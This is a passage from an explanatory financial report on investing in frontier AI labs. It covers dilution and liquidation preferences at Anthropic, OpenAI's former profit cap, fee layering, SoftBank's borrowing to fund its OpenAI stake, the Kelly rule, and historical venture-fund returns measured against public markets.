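| May 2026 | $965 billion | $589.01 | 15.7x | 10.5x | 67% |

The company's valuation rose 15.7x, but dilution reduced the investor's return to 10.5x, about two thirds as much. An investor who bought at a $965 billion valuation and was diluted to the same degree would need the company to be worth about $14.4 trillion to make 10x.

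The amounts raised explain only part of the dilution. The three later rounds raised $13 billion, $30 billion and $65 billion in exchange for 7.1, 7.9 and 6.7 percent of the company. Those sales alone would have left the investor with 80 percent of the original stake instead of 67 percent. Shares for employees probably explain some of the gap, and convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, probably explain more of it. Forge Global lists about 163 million shares at $20.93 or $50.48 alongside the $589.01 shares of May 2026, most likely because earlier notes converted at prices agreed long before. Outsiders could hardly have predicted the dilution from these notes, since the conversion terms of Amazon's notes were still undisclosed in June 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

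The listing diluted existing shareholders again, because Anthropic sold about 1.1 billion new shares to the public and some 310 million to its suppliers, together nearly 8 percent of the enlarged company. Anthropic (2026) priced the shares at $83, after a ten-for-one split in September that the Chinese financial site Eastmoney (2026) reported. The March 2025 price of $56.09 is equivalent to $5.61 after the split, so the listing price was 14.8 times as high. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) gives a valuation of about $1.5 trillion on a fully diluted basis, which includes shares promised but not yet issued. This valuation is about 24 times that of March 2025.

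An investor can avoid dilution by buying more shares in every round, but this usually lowers the multiple. Keeping a 1 percent stake in Anthropic from March 2025 to May 2026 would have cost $615 million at the start and about $1.73 billion more along the way, most of it in the last round. The stake would have been worth $9.65 billion, or 4.1x the total cost. The extra purchases would have added about $1.5 billion of paper profit, but they would have earned much less per dollar than the original investment.

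### Who is paid first

Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which carry rights that the ordinary shares of founders and employees lack. The most important is the liquidation preference, which sets who gets paid first if the company is sold or wound up. With a 1x preference, investors can take back what they paid before ordinary shareholders receive anything. If the preference is non-participating, they must choose between taking that amount and converting to ordinary shares, which entitles them to their percentage of the sale price.

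Suppose late investors paid $20 billion for 20 percent of a lab, at a post-money valuation of $100 billion. Early investors had paid $5 billion and now own 30 percent, and founders and employees own the other half. Both groups of investors have 1x non-participating preferences that rank equally, and the lab has no debt. A sale would pay:

| Sale price | Late investors | Early investors | Founders and employees |
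|---|---|---|---|
| $15 billion | $12 billion (0.6x) | $3 billion (0.6x) | Nothing |
| $60 billion | $20 billion (1x) | $15 billion (3x) | $25 billion |
| $300 billion | $60 billion (3x) | $90 billion (18x) | $150 billion |

At the lowest price, $15 billion, the investors have claims totaling $25 billion, so each group recovers 60 cents on the dollar. At $60 billion, the late investors take their $20 billion refund because converting would give them only 20 percent of the price, or $12 billion. The early investors convert and share the remaining $40 billion with the founders and employees. At $300 billion, both groups of investors do better by converting, so the preferences have no effect.

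Other terms would change these results. If the late investors ranked first, they would take the whole $15 billion in the cheapest sale and the early investors would get nothing. If the late investors' preference were participating, they would collect their $20 billion plus 20 percent of the rest, or $76 billion in the $300 billion sale. Licence-and-hire deals, in which a larger company hires a lab's staff and licenses its technology without buying the lab, may not trigger these rights.

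Some investors also negotiate a guarantee of what their shares will be worth when the company lists. Suppose an investor buys 10 million preferred shares at $100 each, and the company promises that the stake will be worth at least $1 billion at listing. If the shares list at $50, the company must give the investor 20 million ordinary shares instead of 10 million, which further dilutes the other shareholders. The guarantee is worth little if the company fails before listing.

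Forge Global shows a 1x, non-participating preference for each private Anthropic round it lists, with all rounds ranking equally. These preferences total about $118 billion, so a sale at $200 billion, almost 80 percent below the May 2026 valuation, could still have repaid the latest investors in full, provided creditors were not owed too much. But preferred shares normally convert to ordinary shares when a company lists, so buyers in the latest round had this protection for only about six months.

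These terms can matter to a late investor, whose possible gains are limited. In the earlier example, an investor needed 2.5x from a portfolio in which winners returned 5x and losers nothing, so half of the money had to go into winners. If preferences let the losers return 50 cents on the dollar, only 44 percent has to. But preferences add nothing to a very large win, and if later investors are paid first, their preferences may reduce what an early investor receives.

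### When the newest shares set the valuation

A post-money valuation applies the price of the newest shares to every share, even when the others are worth less. In the $60 billion sale above, each percentage point of the lab was worth $1 billion to the late investors and half that to everyone else.

Gornall and Strebulaev (2020), in *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, measured the effect for 135 US unicorns. They used contract terms from legal filings to model the value of each class of shares. Reported post-money valuations averaged 48 percent above the model's fair value, and 14 companies were more than 100 percent above it. At the average gap, a company valued at a reported $1 billion was worth about $680 million. Most of the companies had given their recent investors major protections.

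The 48 percent error arises when someone applies the newest investors' price to other shares. Those investors received the protected shares, so the figure doesn't mean that they overpaid by that much. A fund that bought years earlier, on weaker terms, may report a paper gain that it couldn't obtain in a sale. Employees can likewise overestimate the value of their ordinary shares.

The 48 percent figure is a model's estimate for companies that raised money before the AI boom, and subtracting it from Anthropic's or OpenAI's valuation would be a mistake. Anthropic's preferences were simple and small relative to its price, so its gap was probably much narrower. A public listing removes most of the problem because public buyers pay for ordinary shares.

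### OpenAI's cap on profits

OpenAI once limited how much its investors could gain. When it set up a company in March 2019 to raise outside money, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, so an investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. OpenAI said it expected lower caps in later rounds (OpenAI, 2019).

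The reasoning was that a company that built artificial general intelligence, AI able to outperform people at most valuable work, might become extremely rich. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Sam Altman as saying in 2020 that OpenAI might capture all the future value in the universe, and that this was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have."

OpenAI also warned investors that they might receive nothing even if its technology worked. Its 2019 announcement said that they all signed agreements putting its charter first, even at the expense of their financial stake. The *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement* (2023) of Aestas, LLC, an OpenAI investment vehicle, said on its first page that the company might never make a profit and could reinvest all its cash flow without any obligation to members. According to Heise, OpenAI's website advised investors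 to think of their money as a donation. These terms were arguably a larger problem for premise 4 than the cap, because they allowed OpenAI to earn a fortune without paying any of it out. Investors could still hope to sell their stakes to someone else.

A cap on returns reduces the rare large wins that are supposed to cover an investor's losses. Suppose an investor makes 20 equal bets, of which 19 return nothing and one returns 200x. The portfolio returns 10x without a cap, 5x if the winner is capped at 100x, and only the original investment if it is capped at 20x. In the distribution that Farina and colleagues fitted to venture returns, the average would be about 2.1x if every company had a 100x cap, compared with 2.6x if returns could reach 1,000x.

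The entry price limits recent buyers' returns much more than a 100x cap would. Forge Global gives OpenAI's valuation in its latest listed round as $852 billion. An investor in that round could reach 100x only if OpenAI became worth $85 trillion, before dilution. The caps mattered most to the first investors, and to later ones if OpenAI did give them much lower caps. OpenAI negotiated caps with each investor separately, so outsiders can't be sure whether it did.

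The cap had reportedly begun to loosen before OpenAI removed it. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites 2023 press reports that the cap would rise by 20 percent a year starting in 2025. At that rate, a 100x cap would pass 200x within four years. An investor who had already reached the cap could keep earning up to 20 percent a year, close to the return many venture investors require.

In late 2024, new investors put in $6.6 billion on the condition that it would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a more conventional company without caps, according to The Fletcher School. OpenAI said that ordinary shares would let it raise the capital it needed on conventional terms. According to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, Altman wrote in May 2025 that the capped structure had made sense when one AI effort looked likely to dominate, but not in a world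 with many strong companies. A commentary from Advisor Perspectives (2025) objected that lifting the cap moved OpenAI further from its original nonprofit mission.

OpenAI reached an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, and the new company does not cap investors' returns. The nonprofit gave up its claim to the excess profits and received about 26 percent of the shares. Investors can now keep any returns above the old cap. But Altman's reason for dropping the cap was that OpenAI has many strong rivals, and a lab with many strong rivals is less likely to earn returns that high.

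### Fees between the lab and the investor

Someone who invests through a fund or another vehicle also pays its managers. In the typical fund described earlier, a 3x gain on the holdings became about 2.1x for the limited partners. Single-company special purpose vehicles also charge fees, and sometimes one vehicle buys its stake through another, so the investor pays both sets of fees.

Suppose an investor puts $100 into a lab through two vehicles, one investing through the other, and each charges 5 percent at the start and 20 percent of profits. The first vehicle passes on $95, and the second invests $90.25 in the lab. If the lab's valuation quadruples over five years and dilution reduces the stake to 75 percent of its original size, the shares are worth three times what they cost, or $270.75. The second vehicle keeps $35.15, which is 20 percent of its $175.75 profit on the $95 it received,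 and passes on $235.60. The first vehicle keeps $27.12, which is 20 percent of the $135.60 profit on the investor's $100, and the investor receives $208.48.

A lab that quadrupled in value has produced a net multiple of about 2.1x for the investor. The investor's yearly return is 15.8 percent, compared with 24.6 percent for someone who held the same shares directly. The shares would have to rise 12 percent for the investor to break even.

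Investors who rely on one win to cover many losses can also pay more in fees through single-company vehicles than through a fund. A fund normally takes its share of the profit on the whole portfolio, after subtracting the losses, while separate vehicles don't share losses. The difference grows as the portfolio depends more on a single winner. If an investor puts $20 into each of five labs, and one returns 10x while the others fail, the total is $200. A fund that takes 20 percent of the $100 overall profit leaves the investor with $180. With five separate vehicles and the same profit share, the successful one would take 20 percent of its own $180 profit, leaving $164.

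Corporations and sovereign wealth funds that buy directly from a lab avoid these charges, though they still pay their own staff. Two investors who buy in the same round at the same share price can end up with different returns, one with 3x and the other with 2.1x.

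## What borrowed money and large positions do to the bet

Premise 5 is that the investor can hold until the win arrives. An investor who bought shares outright and has no deadline can usually do that, but one who borrowed the money may not be able to, because the lender can demand repayment while the shares are temporarily worth very little. An investor who puts too much into one bet may also have little left for the next, even if both were good bets.

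### How debt makes the path matter

Suppose an asset costs 100, falls to 40 and then rises tenfold to 400. An investor who paid with their own money ends with 4x despite the fall. A second investor put in 60 and borrowed 40. At the low, the asset is worth exactly what this investor owes, so their stake is worth nothing and the lender may sell everything. If the lender waits, the investor repays 40 out of the 400 and ends with 6x.

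The borrower can also sell some of the holding on the way down. Lenders usually watch the loan-to-value ratio, which is debt divided by the market value of the assets that stand behind it. Suppose the lender acts when the ratio reaches 50 percent, and each time the borrower sells enough to bring it back to 40 percent. That takes four sales before the low, and the borrower then owns a little under half of the original holding. Ignoring interest, the four outcomes are:

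| Investor | Own money left at the low | Final multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Paid 100, no debt | 40 | 4x |
| Paid 60, borrowed 40, lender waits | 0 | 6x |
| Paid 60, borrowed 40, lender sells at the low | 0 | 0x |
| Paid 60, borrowed 40, sells in stages | 11 | 3.1x |

So the careful borrower took more risk than the investor without debt and still earned less, even though the asset quadrupled in value. Selling in stages also requires a market, which shares in a private lab mostly lack.

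Because the debt stays fixed while the asset falls, anyone can work out how large a fall would prompt the lender to act:

fall that triggers a demand = 1 − (current loan-to-value ratio ÷ trigger ratio)

If a loan starts at 40 percent of the collateral's value and the trigger is 50 percent, a 20 percent fall in the collateral's value is enough to reach it. Halving the loan raises the fall needed to 60 percent.

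Even if the asset never loses value, the loan may come due before the borrower knows how the bet turned out. Investors in labs may have to wait five or ten years, so a borrower with a one- or two-year loan has to refinance several times, and each time lenders can refuse or charge more.

### How much to put into one bet

The Kelly rule gives the share of wealth to stake if the aim is to make money grow as fast as possible over a long series of bets. John Kelly, a scientist at Bell Labs, published it in 1956. For a bet that either pays off or loses the whole stake, the rule is:

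share of wealth to stake = p − (1 − p) ÷ b

Here p is the chance of winning and b is the profit per dollar staked if the bet wins. Suppose a bet has a 20 percent chance of returning 15x and an 80 percent chance of total loss, for an expected multiple of 3x. A win earns a profit of 14 dollars per dollar staked, so the rule gives a stake of 0.2 − 0.8 ÷ 14, or about 14 percent of wealth.

An investor who cared only about the average would stake everything. After ten such bets in a row, the average result would be about 59,000 times the starting money. But the investor would have any money at all only if every bet won, and the chance of that is about one in ten million. Smaller stakes give up some of the average in return for surviving the losses:

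| Share of wealth staked each time | Average gain per bet | Compound growth per bet in the long run | Wealth left after ten losses in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 14% | 8.3% | 48% |
| 14% | 29% | 10.1% | 21% |
| 36% | 72% | About zero | 1% |
| 50% | 100% | −13% | 0.1% |

Ten losses in a row happen about 11 percent of the time with these bets. An investor who stakes half their wealth each time will almost certainly go broke eventually, even though the bets triple in value on average.

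The rule assumes that the investor knows the odds, that the bets are independent, that each one settles before the next begins, and that there will be many of them. None of this is true of frontier labs, and most of these differences are reasons to bet less. The most serious is probably misjudging the odds. If the true chance of success is 10 percent, the expected multiple is still 1.5x, but the right stake falls to 3.6 percent. Someone who keeps staking 14 percent will lose about 3 percent of their wealth per bet over time, while someone who stakes 7 percent will roughly hold steady. For this reason, many people who use the rule stake half the amount it gives. In the original example, halving the stake lowers growth by less than two points per bet.

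If an investor owns five labs that would all succeed or fail together, the 14 percent limit applies to all five combined. A pension fund with 1 percent of its assets in labs is well within any of these limits. The rule matters for investors who have put much of their wealth into one company.

### SoftBank's position in OpenAI

SoftBank Group, the Japanese investment company, has probably made the largest bet on any frontier lab using borrowed money. It had put $10.8 billion into OpenAI by the end of September 2025 and $34.6 billion by the end of December. According to IFR's *SoftBank levers up to raise OpenAI stake as new US$100bn round nears* (2026), SoftBank sold all its shares in Nvidia and Deutsche Telekom and some of its T-Mobile shares to help pay for this, and borrowed much of the rest.

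In February 2026 SoftBank agreed to invest another $30 billion in OpenAI, in three instalments. This would bring its total investment to $64.6 billion, for about 13 percent of the company, according to SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). By the end of September SoftBank had paid $54.6 billion and valued its holding at $99.6 billion, according to Singh's *OpenAI Is SoftBank's Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?* (2026). It paid the last $10 billion in October.

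That is a multiple of 1.8x and a paper gain of $45 billion. SoftBank Group's *Q1 FY2026 Earnings Results* (2026) shows the same gain at the end of June, when SoftBank had invested $10 billion less. All of the gain comes from the $34.6 billion invested by the end of 2025, which stood at 2.3x, while the 2026 instalments stood at 1x.

SoftBank raised the money from many sources:

| Date | Source of money | Amount | Terms |
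|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | Sale of listed shares | $10.1 billion | |
| October to December 2025 | Loans against shares in Arm and SoftBank's mobile business | $9.1 billion | Lenders can claim the shares |
| October to December 2025 | Bonds and a bridge loan | $12.6 billion | |
| March 2026 | Second bridge loan | $40 billion, of which SoftBank drew $30 billion | No collateral; due March 2027 |
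| August 2026 | Loan linked to OpenAI shares | $10 billion | A fall in OpenAI's value can require more cash or repayment |
| September 2026 | Loan from about 20 banks | $11.87 billion | Two years |
| July to September 2026 | Dollar and yen bonds | $10 billion and ¥1 trillion | |
| July to September 2026 | Larger loan against Arm shares | $5 billion more, for a total of about $25 billion | Lenders can claim the shares |

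SoftBank uses bridge loans, which are short-term loans that the borrower plans to replace with longer-term financing. In SoftBank Group's *Fiscal 2025 in review*, chief financial officer Yoshimitsu Goto defends this practice by arguing that the best time to sell a holding rarely coincides with the time to make a new investment. SoftBank therefore borrows first and arranges longer-term financing afterwards. Goto also prefers borrowing against shares to selling them, because a seller gives up any later rise in their price.

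The risk is that the borrower may not secure long-term financing before the bridge loan comes due. SoftBank Group's *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) set 25 March 2027 as the deadline for the $40 billion loan. In this case the plan worked. According to SoftBank Group's *Early Repayment of Bridge Loans* (2026), the company decided to repay the remaining $25.9 billion on 15 September, six months early.

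But SoftBank mostly replaced one debt with others. It raised $56.5 billion in the quarter to September, its highest ever, and its financing costs more than doubled to ¥462 billion, or about $3 billion, according to 凤凰网's *软银第二季度净亏损约70亿美元，数据中心预付款与融资成本双重承压* (2026). Those costs are for the whole group, so OpenAI accounts for only part of them. SoftBank's net loss that quarter was ¥1.1 trillion, including a $3.7 billion loss on advance payments for data-center equipment it no longer needed.

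Debt also makes delay more expensive. In September 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company would not list its shares that year. Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026) reports that SoftBank's shares then fell by as much as 13 percent in a day, though other AI news may have contributed. If a listing slips by a year, all shareholders wait longer, but SoftBank also pays another year of interest. Its two-year loan comes due in 2028 whether or not OpenAI has listed.

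### Lending against shares that nobody can easily sell

SoftBank took about four months to arrange the loan linked to OpenAI shares. The Next Web's *SoftBank seeks a second $10bn loan against its OpenAI stake* reports that SoftBank asked for $10 billion in April 2026, cut the target to $6 billion in May because lenders couldn't agree on what the shares were worth, and went back to $10 billion in July.

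SoftBank offered lenders a corporate guarantee when it revived a $10bn loan backed by its OpenAI shares, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *SoftBank revives $10bn OpenAI-backed loan with a new sweetener for lenders*. With a guarantee, lenders can pursue SoftBank itself if the shares don't cover the debt. By contrast, lenders on SoftBank's loans against Arm, the listed chip designer it controls, can claim only the shares SoftBank pledged, so SoftBank could in principle hand over those shares and owe nothing more.

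The lenders were cautious even though the loan was small relative to the stake. At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, SoftBank's 13 percent was worth about $110 billion on paper, roughly 11 times the loan. The Next Web contrasts the loan with the $8 billion that SoftBank borrowed against its Alibaba shares in 2018. Those shares traded in such volume in New York that lenders could have started selling them the morning after a default. A lender holding OpenAI shares would have to find a private buyer, probably when there was little demand for them.

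Sources disagree on what secures the final loan. The Star's *SoftBank books lower Q1 profit, gain on Intel stake* (2026) says SoftBank used its OpenAI stake as collateral. Singh, who describes the terms in more detail, says SoftBank did not formally pledge the shares and that the collateral is the borrower's cash account. Singh and Outlook Business both report that SoftBank may have to add cash or repay the loan if OpenAI's preferred shares fall far enough in value.

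If Singh is right, lenders have avoided much of the difficulty of selling private shares by asking for cash instead. If OpenAI's value fell, SoftBank would then have to find that cash elsewhere, such as from Arm shares or new borrowing. It could also have little warning, because a private company may go months without a new price and then raise money at half its old valuation, whereas a listed share falls gradually in a bad market.

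Semafor's *Masa Son doubles down on AI bets* (2026) points out that SoftBank bought part of its OpenAI stake with a loan, then borrowed against the stake from many of the same lenders. A large loss on OpenAI could therefore make several of SoftBank's main lenders more cautious at once, just when SoftBank needed to refinance.

### Two estimates of how much SoftBank owes

At the end of March 2026, SoftBank's loan-to-value ratio was 17 percent by its own reporting and 33 percent by the rating agency S&P's calculation. S&P's figure is higher because it counts loans backed by shares in the companies SoftBank owns, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *SoftBank's AI Funding Plans to Face Reckoning at Earnings* (2026).

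SoftBank leaves those loans out of its debt and subtracts the same amount from the value of its holdings. This is partly reasonable, because the lenders can't claim SoftBank's other assets, but it makes the ratio of debt to holdings look better. A company with $100 of shares and $40 of debt has a ratio of 40 percent. If $30 of the debt is a loan against some of the shares, SoftBank's method gives $10 of debt and $70 of shares, or 14 percent.

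But the loans against shares don't seem to explain the whole gap. Adding about ¥4.6 trillion of them back to both sides of SoftBank's March accounts raises the ratio only from 17 percent to about 24 percent. SoftBank also counts as debt only half the value of its hybrid bonds, which combine features of debt and shares. Counting them in full, as its consolidated accounts mostly do, brings the ratio to about 25 percent. S&P's calculation must differ from SoftBank's in other ways too, perhaps in how it values cash or unlisted companies.

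SoftBank says it will keep its own measure below 25 percent in normal times and 35 percent in an emergency. When the measure stood at 17 percent, SoftBank's holdings would have had to lose 32 percent of their value for it to reach the lower limit. SoftBank set these limits itself, so crossing one wouldn't automatically oblige it to repay anyone. But SoftBank relies on lenders, and they watch these limits.

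Higher valuations of OpenAI also lower the ratio, which lets SoftBank borrow more. IFR reports that SoftBank raised its estimate of the stake's value by $18.8 billion over the second half of 2025, not counting new investment. Without those increases, the ratio at the end of December would have been about 22 percent instead of 20.6 percent, a fairly small difference. New funding rounds at higher prices supported at least part of the increase in the stake's value.

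S&P has revised its view of the risk twice. In March 2026 it lowered SoftBank's outlook, its view of where the credit rating is heading, from stable to negative. IFR reports that S&P's concerns included that OpenAI would make up 30 percent of the portfolio and that hard-to-sell investments would make up half. The cost of insuring SoftBank's debt against default rose to about 355 basis points, or $355,000 a year for $10 million of debt, according to Bloomberg's *SoftBank Group CDS Rises to Near Year-High on S&P Outlook Cut* (2026).

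On 16 July S&P returned SoftBank's outlook to stable. Arm's share price had risen so much that S&P expected its own version of the ratio to have fallen to between 20 and 25 percent by June. It was no more confident about OpenAI, whose credit its analyst Makiko Yoshimura called "very weak". SoftBank's rating, BB+, was still one step below investment grade. The Japanese agency JCR rates SoftBank higher and saw no immediate need for a change, but its analysts Motonishi and Muramatsu warned that the portfolio's value could become more volatile as unlisted AI companies make up more of it.

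The Kelly rule can justify a position of 30 percent in one company. If OpenAI will either return 5x from its $852 billion valuation or become worthless, a stake of that size requires a 44 percent chance of success. If failure would cost only half the money, a 24 percent chance is enough. But a 5x return would make OpenAI worth about $4.3 trillion before dilution, and the rule doesn't account for the debt.

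### Whether the other assets cover the debt

SoftBank's defenders say it could lose everything it put into OpenAI and still pay its debts. 赵 quotes Richard Kaye, a portfolio manager at the investment firm Comgest, in *单日大跌超10%，软银重押OpenAI的代价开始显现？*. Kaye argues that a disappointment at OpenAI would be a one-time loss and need not leave SoftBank short of cash. SoftBank's policy is to keep enough cash to cover two years of bond repayments. At the end of June 2026, it had ¥2.3 trillion available, including an unused credit line, against ¥1.5 trillion of bonds due. However, the policy doesn't cover bank loans, and a bank loan initially provided most of the money for OpenAI in 2026.

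SoftBank's figures allow a rough test of Kaye's argument. The table starts from SoftBank's own ratio and assumes that the company borrowed the full $20 billion for the July and October instalments. It counts the whole OpenAI stake as SoftBank's and leaves out interest, other purchases and later changes in loans against shares.

| Case | Loan-to-value ratio by SoftBank's method |
|---|---|
| As reported, 30 June 2026 | 13% |
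| At share prices on 5 August 2026 | 15.5% |
| Same prices, plus $20 billion borrowed for OpenAI | 19% |
| Then OpenAI becomes worthless | 25% |
| Then Arm's share price halves, but OpenAI holds its value | 27% |
| Then both happen | 40% |

Kaye's argument mostly holds if OpenAI fails alone. Even a total loss would leave SoftBank near its normal limit, with assets worth about four times its net debt. The argument is harder to defend if Arm falls too, because Arm made up 60 percent of SoftBank's holdings at the end of June. Arm designs chips for a market that AI spending has lifted, so bad news for OpenAI could easily hurt Arm. S&P's method would probably give higher ratios in every row.

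Arm's shares fell 23 percent between 30 June and 5 August, which explains most of the rise in SoftBank's loan-to-value ratio from 13 to 15.5 percent. Goto writes that SoftBank can directly control this ratio, unlike the value of its assets. It can choose how much to borrow and sell shares to repay debt. But the ratio also depends on market prices, and selling shares to lower it after a crash would be a forced sale. The argument for patient investing holds only if investors can avoid such sales.

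Goto's other defence is that SoftBank's returns on Alibaba and Arm were far higher than the cost of its debt. That is true and gives lenders a fair reason to trust the company. But two very large successes are a small sample for judging the next bet, and SoftBank picked these examples after knowing the results. Amir Anvarzadeh of the research firm Asymmetric Advisors thinks OpenAI may be worth no more than $300 billion, which would make SoftBank's 13 percent worth about $39 billion, or 0.6 times what it paid. But 凤凰网 reports, citing people familiar with OpenAI's latest round, that the round values the company at $1.25 trillion, which would put the stake at roughly $160 billion before dilution.

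Singh reports that SoftBank's energy subsidiary plans to build and own a large data-center campus in Ohio and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. If OpenAI ran short of money, SoftBank could face a loss on its OpenAI shares, a demand from its lenders and a tenant that couldn't pay the rent.

### The labs' own fixed bills

Even an investor who hasn't borrowed can own a leveraged claim, because a lab has to pay its suppliers before its shareholders gain anything. Anthropic, for example, has computing commitments of roughly $800 billion, mostly for future years.

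The Broadcom and Microsoft contracts described earlier together average about $32 billion a year, about two thirds of Anthropic's reported revenue run rate of $47 billion around May 2026. Revenue has been growing quickly, and the company presumably signed the contracts because it expected that to continue. The cash Anthropic held in mid-2026 and raised at its listing, about $249 billion in all, would cover less than a third of the $800 billion even if the company had spent none of it. The rest has to come from customers, lenders or new shareholders, whose stakes would dilute those of existing shareholders.

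A simplified example shows how fixed contracts affect a lab's profits. The lab has revenue of $150 billion a year and spends $100 billion on computing and $20 billion on everything else, leaving $30 billion in profit. In one version it must pay the $100 billion whatever happens, and in the other it can adjust its computing in proportion to revenue.

| Yearly revenue | Profit with fixed computing contracts | Profit with adjustable computing |
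|---|---|---|
| $180 billion | $60 billion | $40 billion |
| $150 billion | $30 billion | $30 billion |
| $120 billion | Zero | $20 billion |
| $90 billion | Loss of $30 billion | $10 billion |

With fixed computing contracts, a 20 percent change in revenue either doubles the lab's profit or eliminates it. If the lab can adjust its computing, the same change in revenue moves profit by only a third. The fixed case also assumes that the lab already has enough capacity to serve the extra customers, and securing that capacity is the main reason to sign such contracts.

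A computing commitment differs from a loan because the lab gets computing in return for its payments. If chips become scarce, a contract signed earlier at a lower price is valuable. If computing becomes cheap or demand falls, the lab pays more than the computing is worth, unless it can resell the capacity or renegotiate. Suppliers might agree to renegotiate, especially those that own shares in the lab, but shareholders can't count on it.

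Treating the whole $800 billion as debt gives an upper limit on the leverage from these contracts. Anthropic's shares were worth about $1.5 trillion at the listing price, so its business before computing bills would be worth about $2.3 trillion. A 10 percent fall in that value, or $230 billion, would reduce the value of the shares by about 15 percent. The true effect is probably smaller, because Anthropic will pay over many years and can use or resell much of the computing. An investor who borrowed 40 percent of the purchase price would lose 25 percent of their own money if the shares fell 15 percent.

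## What venture funds and earlier technology booms returned

Investors in venture funds have relied on a few big wins for decades, and many older funds have paid out nearly everything they ever will. Returns depended heavily on when a fund started. Funds from the mid-1990s earned far more than the stock market, while funds from 1999 and 2000, which raised much more money, earned considerably less.

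### Comparing a fund with the stock market

Neither a multiple nor a yearly return accounts for what the money could have earned elsewhere. The public market equivalent (PME) compares a fund with a stock index that received the same cash flows on the same dates:

PME = sum of (each payout ÷ index level that day) ÷ sum of (each payment in ÷ index level that day)

If the result is above 1, the fund beat the index. Suppose an investor pays $100 into a fund and gets money back twice:

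| Date | Cash flow | Index level | Cash flow adjusted for the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $100 paid in | 1.0 | $100 |
| Year 3 | $60 paid out | 1.5 | $40 |
| Year 6 | $100 paid out | 2.0 | $50 |

The adjusted payouts come to $90, so the PME is 0.9, even though the fund returned 1.6x and about 10 percent a year. The same $100 in the index would have grown to $150 by year three. After taking out $60, the investor would have had $90 left, which would have grown to $120 by year six, when the fund paid only $100. If the index had stayed flat, the PME would have been 1.6.

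When a fund still owns companies, their estimated value counts as a final payout, so a young fund's PME is largely a paper figure.

### Returns by starting year

In *How Do Private Equity Investments Perform Compared to Public Equity?*, Harris, Jenkinson and Kaplan (2015) calculated PMEs against the S&P 500 for 1,085 North American venture funds that started between 1984 and 2010. They used the after-fee cash records of almost 300 institutional investors. Because these records reflect losses on failed companies, they avoid much of the selection problem that Cochrane had to correct for. The average PME was 1.23.

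The latest full update is Harris, Jenkinson and colleagues (2023), in *Has persistence persisted in private equity?*, which follows 1,408 US venture funds to the end of 2020 and puts the average at 1.29. The average hides very large differences between starting years:

| Starting year | Funds | Average multiple | Average PME | Share of value still on paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 29 | 5.4x | 3.03 | 0% |
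| 1996 | 18 | 6.7x | 4.17 | 0% |
| 1997 | 44 | 3.7x | 2.91 | 0% |
| 1998 | 54 | 1.9x | 1.73 | 1% |
| 1999 | 88 | 0.9x | 0.75 | 1% |
| 2000 | 112 | 0.9x | 0.71 | 2% |
| 2006 | 79 | 1.6x | 0.82 | 19% |
| 2010 | 31 | 3.0x | 1.34 | 49% |
| 2013 | 55 | 3.7x | 1.95 | 73% |
| 2015 | 91 | 2.1x | 1.32 | 87% |

The mid-1990s funds could sell their companies at boom prices, while the 1999 and 2000 funds bought at those prices. As in the worked example, the 2006 funds returned a respectable multiple but still fell well short of the index.

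The funds of 1995 to 1997 in this sample raised about $12 billion, and those of 1999 and 2000 raised about $70 billion. The simple average of the six yearly PMEs from 1995 to 2000 is 2.2, but weighting each year by the money raised lowers it to roughly 1.2. The average year's funds did very well, but because most of the money arrived late in the boom, the average dollar did only modestly well.

In 2015, Harris and colleagues looked for this pattern across funds' starting years. They added up two years of commitments to venture funds and divided the total by the value of the US stock market. Moving from the lowest quarter of inflows to the highest was associated with a fall of 0.39 in the PME and 0.83 in the multiple. But they had only 18 starting years, and one boom and bust accounts for much of the variation.

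The measure would also miss most of the money behind AI labs, because it counts only what investors promise to venture funds.

Newer funds appear to have done better. Every starting year from 2007 to 2015 had an average PME above 1 in the 2023 update, but at least half of the value of funds started in 2011 or later was still in unsold investments. According to MSCI's *Private Capital Benchmarks Summary Q1 2026* (2026), venture funds worldwide gained 50 percent in 2021, lost 21 percent in 2022 and gained 21 percent in 2025. Over the five years to March 2026 they returned 20 percent in total, compared with 27 percent for shares in small listed companies. US funds had seven losing quarters in a row from January 2022, according to Cambridge Associates.

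Cash payouts have recovered more slowly than valuations. MSCI reports that private equity funds, including venture funds, were paying out at roughly half their pre-2022 rate. Its figures exclude investments that institutions make directly in companies, and so leave out much of the money invested in the labs.

### What remains after adjusting for risk

A fund can have a PME above 1 just because it took more market risk. Suppose an investor puts $100 of their own money and $100 of borrowed money into an index fund, and the index doubles, making the holding worth $400. After repaying $130, including interest, the investor has $270. Someone who invested $100 without borrowing would have $200, so the PME is 1.35 even though the investor showed no skill.

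Korteweg and Nagel (2013), in *Risk-Adjusting the Returns to Venture Capital*, developed a more general version of the PME to deal with this. Their method discounts cash flows in a way that fits both the interest on safe bonds and the return on the stock market over the period, so a leveraged index fund, which combines the two, gets no credit for beating the index. They found that investments in individual startups earned substantially more than their risk called for, while the excess return on venture funds was close to zero.

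Fees probably explain part of that gap, since startup returns are measured before fees and fund returns after them. If so, venture managers found companies worth more than they cost, but their investors kept little of the benefit.

In the 2016 version, Korteweg and Nagel report that the adjustment matters most when share prices are rising strongly. It may matter less over 1984 to 2010 as a whole. When Harris and colleagues compared venture funds with an index leveraged to a beta of 2, the average PME was 1.27 instead of 1.23. But that period included the poor stock markets of the 2000s, which hurt a leveraged index.

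In *Risk Adjustment in Private Equity Returns*, Korteweg (2019) reviewed the literature and concluded that the average venture fund beat similarly risky shares before 2000, but had since matched or trailed them after fees. This is less encouraging than the 2023 update, which found strong results for funds started since 2007. The two are hard to compare because much of the newer funds' value was still unrealized. Share prices also rose strongly in the 2010s, so ordinary PMEs may have overstated the funds' performance.

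### The typical fund and the best managers

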